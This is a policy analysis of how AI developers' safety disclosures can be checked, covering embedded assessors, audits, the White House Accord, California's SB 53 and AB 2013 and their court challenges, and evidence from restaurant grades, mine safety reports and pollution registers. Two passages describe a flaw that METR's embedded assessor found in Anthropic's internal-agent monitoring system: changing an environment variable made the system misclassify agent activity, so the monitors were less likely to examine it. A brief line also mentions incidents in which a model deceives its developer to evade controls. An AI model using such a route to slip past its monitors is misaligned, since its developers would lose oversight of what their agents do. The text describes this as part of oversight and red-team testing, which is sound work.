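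Testers can learn more if developers let them use unreleased models. For a 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, the research organisation that also tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1, access to their most capable internal models. The April paper calls this report the first assessment of internal use to cover several companies. METR noted that some developers track their internal use of computing power more thoroughly than others. If a company has no record of the computing power its agents used, an assessor may be unable to verify its claims even if the company cooperates fully.

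### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works at the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses have long had inspectors on site. METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents.

He found several new vulnerabilities. In one, changing an environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made the system misclassify an internal agent's activity, so the monitors became much less likely to examine that activity. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside tester querying the model would probably never have found it.

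METR did this kind of work again in July and August, when it and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could question staff about the data and ask for a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI let them in after the damage was done, and they depended on what it chose to provide.

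Both assessments were short and narrow, and neither gives reason to trust the rest of the company's systems, but they show that the method can find faults a developer has missed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the September proposal by Charnock and colleagues, sets out terms for making this routine. Assessors would work continuously and examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. They would see what the company's own risk assessors see. If the company refused a request, it would have to explain why.

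Assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessor would tell readers whether a redaction mattered to the conclusions. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and to a government agency if other measures failed. The developer would publish its response to each set of recommendations.

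Developers have reasons to resist outside assessors, who may overhear trade secrets and whose notes may become evidence in court. A US judge once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While the scheme is voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing assessors. Companies also have a reason to avoid writing candid summaries of their training data, which may likewise become evidence against them.

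Some ways of reassuring developers would defeat the purpose of outside assessment. For example, the proposal mentions exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the assessor publishes anything. A company could then invite assessors, learn what they found and leave if the findings were bad. An exit clause would do less harm if the assessor could still announce that the company had withdrawn.

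Assessors could also become less independent over time. Few organisations can do this work, and an assessor who hopes to work for the developer may be reluctant to criticise it. The proposal recommends waiting periods before assessors take jobs at a developer's competitors, mainly to protect secrets. A US banking rule addresses the conflict more directly by requiring certain senior examiners to wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised.

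### Officials and employees

Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can investigate a general-purpose model without an invitation from its provider. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the source code. A provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request risks a fine.

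These powers still depend on officials knowing what to ask for and companies answering properly. An official with a legal right to records may have to go to court to get them, as California's complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas suggests. Confidentiality rules can also prevent officials from publishing what they learn, so the public has to trust that they looked carefully.

Employees may know about a problem long before any official asks about it. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails. It published the article on 29 September, about two months after the attack, so the warnings became public too late to prevent it.

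SB 53 protects staff who report dangers to officials, but that protection does not cover giving emails to a newspaper. Many employees also see only one part of a company's work and may misjudge the whole. Officials can use a tip to decide which records to demand, then use those records to confirm or refute the tip.

Embedded assessors may offer another way to check a disclosure. The September proposal notes that employees might tell someone on site about concerns they have not raised with management. That could make assessors more effective, but developers may see it as one more reason to keep them out.

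### Audits and auditors

An auditor compares a company's conduct with a set of criteria, so the result depends on the criteria and on what the auditor examines. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company reviewed every alert from its monitoring system without establishing anything about the activity the system missed.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes several ways an apparently independent assessment can fail. The assessor may have helped design the controls it is judging. The contract may exclude the most serious risks, and customers may mistake a narrow favourable finding for approval of the whole system. A developer may dispute a bad finding or press the assessor to soften it. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments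 and could benefit from such rules, but the weaknesses are familiar from other kinds of auditing.

Competition among auditors can make the problem worse. A careful auditor takes longer, charges more and is more likely to find faults, so a developer that only wants a certificate has an incentive to hire someone else. In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a technology auditor argues for rules partly because they would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

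AI audits also require an unusual mix of skills. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while traditional auditors know how to examine evidence and internal controls. Neither background covers the whole job. Technical results also go out of date quickly. A new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC combines a conventional audit with quarterly tests of AI agents.

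### The White House Accord

Several of the largest developers are about to hire auditors under a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four commitments:

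1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure the company deals with their findings.

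Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The accord also set no dates at first. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors, form their internal teams and announce a plan for their controls by 31 December.

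The accord gives auditors a clear question, whether the controls work, but little else about their remit is public. Desai notes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. It also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). A company could therefore say it had kept the promise whether it hired a technical organisation to attack its monitoring system for months or a consultancy to review its paperwork for a week.

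The White House's December statement makes the auditor's job somewhat less clear by using the phrase "monitor model safety". That could mean continuous oversight of the models themselves, a much larger task than assessing a company's controls.

Another gap is that the auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments Mascellino lists requires a company to publish them. Illinois's mandatory audits, which begin in 2028, come with rules on both independence and publication.

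The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, a month after the December deadline for hiring auditors to assess those controls. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and its board committee could review compliance in January before the auditor had tested anything.

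## What legal compulsion adds and where it stops

Voluntary reporting ends when a company decides to stop, as Anthropic and Mistral did with the 2025 transparency index. A legislature can require companies to report, prescribe what a report contains and punish a false one. But the law needs officials to enforce it and courts to uphold it. It will not apply to some companies, and in the United States, Congress may override it.

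### What a mandate adds

A mandate reaches companies that would rather stay silent. In the earlier example of five firms, disclosure cost 15, so the firms worth 40 and 20 stayed silent and each sold for 30. If a law made them disclose, buyers could tell them apart, but the firms would keep only 25 and 5 after spending a combined 30 on disclosure. The mandate is worthwhile only if the information is worth more than 30 to buyers or the public.

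A mandate can also protect companies that already disclose. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of SB 53 codifies practices that the major companies already claim to follow, which makes competition fairer. A developer that publishes its risk assessments has less reason to fear that a rival will gain by withholding its own.

Reports become comparable only if the law prescribes a form. Every provider answers the same questions in the EU's training data template, so researchers could grade the summaries against a single list. AB 2013 prescribes no form, and Shen and colleagues see California's privacy notices as a warning. Those notices also lacked a standard format, and critics called them "functionally useless".

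Finally, a mandate can make a false statement an offence in itself. Officials could already use general consumer law against some false claims, but they might have to argue that a safety report counted as a business practice that misled customers. Under SB 53, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is a violation, subject to the law's good-faith defence.

### What happened with food labels

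US officials have done little to check nutrition labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite as a model. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, Shen and colleagues write that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard labels in 1973 because consumers wanted to know more about processed food. When the agency tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content.

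From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading food labels. That count understates its efforts, because injunctions are a drastic remedy and the FDA has milder ones, such as warning letters. But the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, also stopped using random samples to verify them, so they had no good way to know whether labels were becoming more accurate.

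Private lawsuits only partly filled the gap. Federal law doesn't let consumers sue over labels, though some state laws do. Competitors can sue over deceptive claims, and the juice company POM Wonderful won the right to sue Coca-Cola over a drink advertised as containing pomegranate. At the time, federal officials were investigating POM's claims that pomegranate juice prevents disease.

AI regulators have far less to review than the FDA, which faces hundreds of thousands of claims on food packages. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, so a small team could read every framework they publish. But checking each claim is much harder, because OpenAI's rivals can't buy a sample of its training data to test, as a juice maker can with a rival's juice.

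### Fines and staff

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. As a share of that revenue, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is:

$1 million ÷ $17 billion ≈ 0.006%

Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. The maximum civil penalty under AB 2013 is $2,500 per violation, which Anthropic took in every little more than a second. In the EU, fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models can reach 3% of annual turnover. For a company with four quarters like this one, that would be about $2 billion, or 12% of a quarter's revenue.

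Money and staff for enforcement also vary. Shen and colleagues say a disclosure law should name a lead agency, give it adequate resources and scale penalties to the violation, and they find that AB 2013 does none of these. California's Department of Justice has since requested money to monitor and enforce the law, according to Popular AI. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new office, and the EU's AI Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model.

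AI expertise may be scarcer than money. Shen and colleagues think California's government has little of it, though the state is recruiting. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

Officials also need a way to find violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, points out that SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so tips may be harder to get there.

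### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and companies can invoke it too. A disclosure law's chances in court depend heavily on which test the judges apply.

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech, including opinions on disputed subjects | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it |
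| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a rule that directly advances it without going further than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own product or service | A reasonable connection to preventing deception or, in some courts, another public interest, and no undue burden |

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. Philip Zauderer had offered to represent women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about its terms.

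In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that reasoning. California had required licensed clinics for pregnant women, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The justices refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. They also ruled against a requirement that unlicensed clinics disclose that they were unlicensed, because California had not shown a real need for it and the prescribed wording could drown out a clinic's own message. Even a requirement to disclose a plain fact can therefore fail if it is badly justified or too burdensome.

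*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) applied these principles to technology companies. A California law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on how they moderated content, including whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the reports were not commercial speech and that the law forced companies to reveal opinions on contested political subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The state later agreed not to enforce them.

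### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California in December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law compels it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok, and that the court should apply strict scrutiny. It also calls the law too vague. California replies that the summaries contain factual information about a product, which helps people compare systems and judge where biases or limits might come from.

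On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so companies still had to comply.

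The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed standard for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. A loss for California could have effects well beyond training data. Simpson warns in *xAI v. Bonta* that the case could set a precedent that invalidates or weakens transparency laws across the country.

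A requirement to disclose the number of data points in a dataset looks easier to defend than a requirement to publish a safety framework. The number of data points is a fact about a product, like the calories in a meal. A safety framework is closer to the reports in *X Corp.*, because a developer has to explain which risks it considers catastrophic and what precautions it thinks sufficient. The state would reply that the framework describes the company's own safety practices rather than its political views.

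The Ninth Circuit's November 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws may be relevant to AI. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the state can require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but the court temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If judges treated AI similarly, rules requiring companies to disclose risk assessments would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than rules requiring them to disclose release dates or test scores.

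### Trade secrets and security

A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors don't know it. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. The harm would also be permanent, because a court can't undo a disclosure the way it can refund a fine.

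xAI also says the law takes its property without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. That case concerned data that pesticide makers gave the government in order to sell their products. The Court saw no taking where a company had submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure, but it did see a possible one where the law had promised confidentiality. California can argue that anyone who launches a chatbot there now knows the rules. The argument is weaker for models released between 2022 and the law's passage in 2024, which AB 2013 also covers.

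California's lawyers respond that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. A developer might have good reason to hide the exact mixture of sources that makes its model better at mathematics, but it has much less reason to hide whether it trains on customers' conversations. A rival would gain little from knowing this, and customers have an obvious interest in it.

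Security can also justify withholding details. When METR's assessor found a way to make Anthropic's monitoring system overlook an internal agent, publishing the method before Anthropic fixed the flaw would have helped anyone trying to evade the monitors. The case for secrecy was weaker after the fix. Security does not justify withholding an embarrassing test result that an attacker cannot use, such as the number of emergencies a triage model misses.

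Redaction lets a company publish a document without its sensitive details, and confidential filing gives those details to officials. SB 53 uses both, while AB 2013 has no redaction clause and instead asks for less detail. A weakness of redaction under SB 53 is that the company decides what to remove. If a developer redacted the number of tests its safeguards failed and cited cybersecurity, readers would know that something was missing but could not judge whether the reason was valid. The Attorney General could try to obtain the original, but might have no reason to ask for it.

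Someone therefore has to compare the two versions routinely. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have access to the unredacted documents. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed that developers file confidentially with the government. The government would publish an aggregate report each year and could order accredited assessors to examine a company when it had cause.

### Who is not covered

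Most developers have no duties under SB 53, since few have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Critics quoted by Brookings worry that companies will stay just below that threshold, or structure themselves to stay under the $500 million revenue line. The law counts affiliates' revenue, which makes the revenue line harder to avoid. But a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would not count as a large developer, regardless of what models it had built.

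A fixed threshold can also become outdated. Critics of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, feared that it would cover routine development but miss smaller, more efficiently trained models with worrying capabilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 0.6 × 10²⁶ next year. A newcomer could then build an equally capable model without crossing the threshold that would make it a frontier developer.

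AB 2013 has no threshold for size or computation, so it covers far more companies than SB 53 but requires much less of each. Extending SB 53's requirements to every developer would be expensive, while limiting AB 2013 to the largest developers would exclude many models whose training data matters to artists and authors.

Disclosure laws also have limited reach across borders. The EU's rules cover providers anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on its market, but a developer can stay out of that market. A foreign company may also publish an open-weight model without staff or property where people download it, which makes a fine hard to collect. Chinese developers are the most important case, since several release capable open-weight models and few publish safety results.

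Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that governments can regulate how AI is used within their borders but have much less control over the development of frontier systems, which happens worldwide. The same limit applies to disclosure rules, but U.S. rules can still be useful because most of the companies with the strongest models are American.

### Attempts to override state laws

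Federal law takes priority over conflicting state law, so Congress could replace state disclosure laws with a weaker national one, or override them without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried other routes. The executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. Koonin also lists a White House legislative framework from March 2026 and a June order that relied on voluntary measures and ruled out mandatory licensing. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the Justice Department backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. That law doesn't concern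 disclosure, but the case shows that the administration will take a developer's side in court.

Proposals in Congress have become less hostile to state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) judged that its wording could displace the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override.

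A federal law can be broader than the state laws in one respect and narrower in another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that under the June draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing harm. Developers could therefore have to report a theft of model weights before anyone was hurt, which California does not require. But the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include. It also excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less, some of which have basic duties under state law.

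Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan has since revised it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it by 4 December, including the revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stronger state laws.

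None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Companies are also lobbying for their own versions. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI has endorsed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws become a national standard in practice, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

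### Is transparency the right requirement?

In a report for AEI, Bailey defends mandated transparency as the place to start. A duty to publish a framework and follow it still works when methods change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also see disclosure as a first step, and say SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build up independent assessment, ensure that officials get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

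Americans for Responsible Innovation considers SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. It mainly objects that the law does not require companies to reduce the risks they disclose. SB 53 would allow a developer to publish a framework saying that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the subject unimportant. The group also objects that the law gives officials no emergency powers if a disclosure reveals an imminent danger.

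These two camps disagree more about how much time there is than about the goal. A few rounds of reports could help lawmakers write better safety standards if serious harm is some years away, but the reports may come too late if it could happen next year. To address the worry about obsolete rules, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that an agency, not Congress, set binding standards and revise them on a fixed cycle. That would be quicker than amending a statute, but the agency would still have to know what good safety practice is, and developers disagree about that.

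Others object to the cost of disclosure. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance fears that differing state AI laws will be as costly as differing state privacy laws, which estimates cited in its *TPA Comments on AI Action Plan* say cost the US economy up to $112 billion a year. According to Brookings, some venture capital investors worry that even start-ups not covered by SB 53 will face higher costs, because customers and investors will come to expect similar documents from them. Shen and colleagues, who favour better disclosure, add that enforcing paperwork requirements can divert staff from pursuing more harmful conduct.

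The privacy figure is weak evidence about frontier AI laws. Privacy rules affect a huge number of businesses and vary from state to state, while the three frontier laws are nearly identical and cover a few wealthy companies. The cost argument is stronger against AB 2013, which also applies to small developers, and it would become stronger against the frontier laws if other states passed conflicting versions. A federal law could prevent such conflicts without being weak. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts a narrow override of state laws, but only in exchange for a strong federal framework.

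### What the federal bills would add

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. SB 53 gives state officials no such power.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
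| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with one Republican among its three backers | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

A company that omits a test result under SB 53 can still release its model and may never face a penalty. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, an official could withhold approval until the company supplied the result, and the delay might cost far more than $1 million. The company would also have more to gain from a misleading report, so the regulator would need to run its own tests.

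*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes another proposal, a framework published in October by Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. SB 53 already requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't require companies to disclose publicly how much of their research is done by AI.

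Any of these systems would take time to build. A paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a federal blueprint published by OpenAI as "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, reports cannot be compared without agreed tests, and audits need qualified auditors. The SAFE AI Act leaves some time for this preparation, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

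## Whether disclosure changes what organisations do

Requiring a company to publish its safety record does not necessarily make it safer. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers have to estimate what the company would have done without it, usually by comparing it with similar organisations that did not have to disclose. Most AI disclosure laws are too new for such a comparison. Studies of disclosure rules for restaurants, mines and factories offer better evidence, although the best-known result is weaker than it first appeared.

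### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. County officials voted for hygiene grades a month later, and inspectors began issuing them on 16 January 1998. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results. Under the new system, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant lost five points for keeping food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches.

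In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, along with tax records of each restaurant's revenue. Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times. Until a city did so, its restaurants still received a card after an inspection but could choose not to display it. Jin and Leslie could therefore estimate the effects of compulsory and optional display separately.

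| Estimated change after grading began | Display compulsory | Display optional |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| Revenue of an A-grade restaurant | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness | −20% | −13% |

Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Once restaurants had to display the cards, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant. Revenue rose by only 0.7% at restaurants with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C, so owners had a financial reason to clean their kitchens.

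Where displaying grade cards was optional, revenue did not differ significantly between restaurants with different grades. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers misunderstood missing cards. News reports had stressed that display was compulsory, so people may have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. An owner could then hide a B without losing much revenue. Inspection scores rose almost as much under optional display as under compulsory display, but this is weak evidence for voluntary disclosure, because many owners probably expected display to become compulsory soon.

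The scores may also have become less reliable. After grading began, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, most likely because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. Some of the improvement in scores therefore probably came from generous marking. The hospital figures mattered so much because they suggested that restaurants had also become safer.

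### The dispute over food poisoning

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the hospital result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They had planned a trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and found that food-poisoning admissions varied too much for them to detect even a 20% fall reliably. To understand why Los Angeles had looked so different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and collected laboratory-confirmed cases, which are far more numerous than admissions.

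The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Investigators traced much of it to contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. The original study had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which was largely unaffected. As the outbreak faded, illness fell faster in Los Angeles than in the comparison group, which made the grades appear responsible.

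Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, but its salmonella rate fell too.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles began grading | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis as if the other counties of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed its grading policy, yet the analysis appeared to show that grades had reduced hospital admissions there by about as much as in Los Angeles. When the researchers corrected the statistical model, the effect disappeared.

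In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was pronounced only relative to the centre and north of the state, and insignificant relative to the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties as well. This could have happened if, for instance, restaurant chains raised their standards across the region. But the outbreak is the better explanation, because the grades' effect on neighbouring counties would not explain why the decline began before 1998, or why it was twice as steep that year in Orange County as in Los Angeles County.

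The correction has wide consequences because the health finding had become the standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after the 2003 study. Officials and commentators cited the finding in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified. The finding was also central to the work of Fung, Graham and Weil, whose action cycle underlies much of the case for disclosure.

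Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the grades still stands, but it is unclear how much safer the food became. Grading has also had problems elsewhere. *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concentrating on San Diego and New York. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho found that San Diego's grades had become inflated and that New York's inspectors scored inconsistently.

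### Mine safety records

The strongest evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from American mines. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act that required companies with publicly traded securities to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports.

Before Dodd-Frank, the federal mine safety agency had posted inspection results on its website since 2000, usually within 24 hours, but few people visited the site, and compiling one company's record took some work. The law required each company to add up the figures for all its mines and send them to investors. It also required companies to announce any order concerning an imminent danger to miners within four business days.

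*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used a method called difference-in-differences to compare mines belonging to the 151 companies covered by the rule with mines whose owners did not file such reports. If injuries fell from 100 to 80 at the first group of mines and from 100 to 90 at the second, the method would attribute 10 of the 20 avoided injuries to the rule, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

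Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. These improvements came with lower output per hour worked at coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

The researchers tested the assumption behind these figures. The two groups had followed similar trends from 2000 to mid-2010. They had also reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that followed earlier disasters but applied to every mine. This suggests that public anger alone did not explain the difference after 2010. Inspectors did not appear to be helping companies by downgrading serious violations to types that companies could leave out of their reports. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* explains that mine operators report safety information to the agency themselves, so the injury figures may be less reliable than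 the citation figures.

Investors seem to have supplied the pressure. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Funds that advertised socially responsible investment reacted most strongly. Mutual-fund ownership fell more than twice as much after an announcement to investors as when the order appeared only on the agency's website.

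### Pollution cuts on paper

Under the Toxics Release Inventory, the pollution register that Congress created in 1986, manufacturers reported 46% fewer toxic releases in 1999 than in 1988. But the factories calculated the figures themselves, and *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes several reasons to doubt that disclosure caused the whole decline.

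Some of the fall came from changes in reporting rather than changes in what factories did. A factory might classify an activity as recycling one year and as part of its production process the next, which removed it from the register. One study of reported waste between 1991 and 1994 attributed half of the reductions to such changes. Reporting changes could also raise the figures. When pulp and paper mills adopted new ways of estimating their methanol emissions, the reported figures for some mills rose tenfold.

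Plants could also drop out of the data. A plant that used less than 10,000 pounds of a chemical in a year generally did not have to report releases of it. If a plant that released 2,000 pounds cut its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, the register would show its releases falling to zero, even if it still released nearly as much. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this kind of non-reporting could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

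Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' emissions reports with readings from government air monitors. The large drops that companies reported did not always match the monitor readings. The researchers also checked the reports against Benford's law, which says that in many sets of real measurements, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. Numbers that are made up or crudely estimated tend not to follow this pattern. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow it, which suggests that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately.

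Even accurate totals could have encouraged the wrong improvements. The register measured releases in pounds, regardless of toxicity, so a company could improve its ranking by cutting heavy releases of a relatively harmless chemical. Lists of the worst polluters also encouraged quick fixes, because executives wanted to be off the list by the following year. Reported releases fell by 37% in the first five years and by only 10% in the next five. However, releases of carcinogens fell more than twice as fast as total releases between 1995 and 1999.

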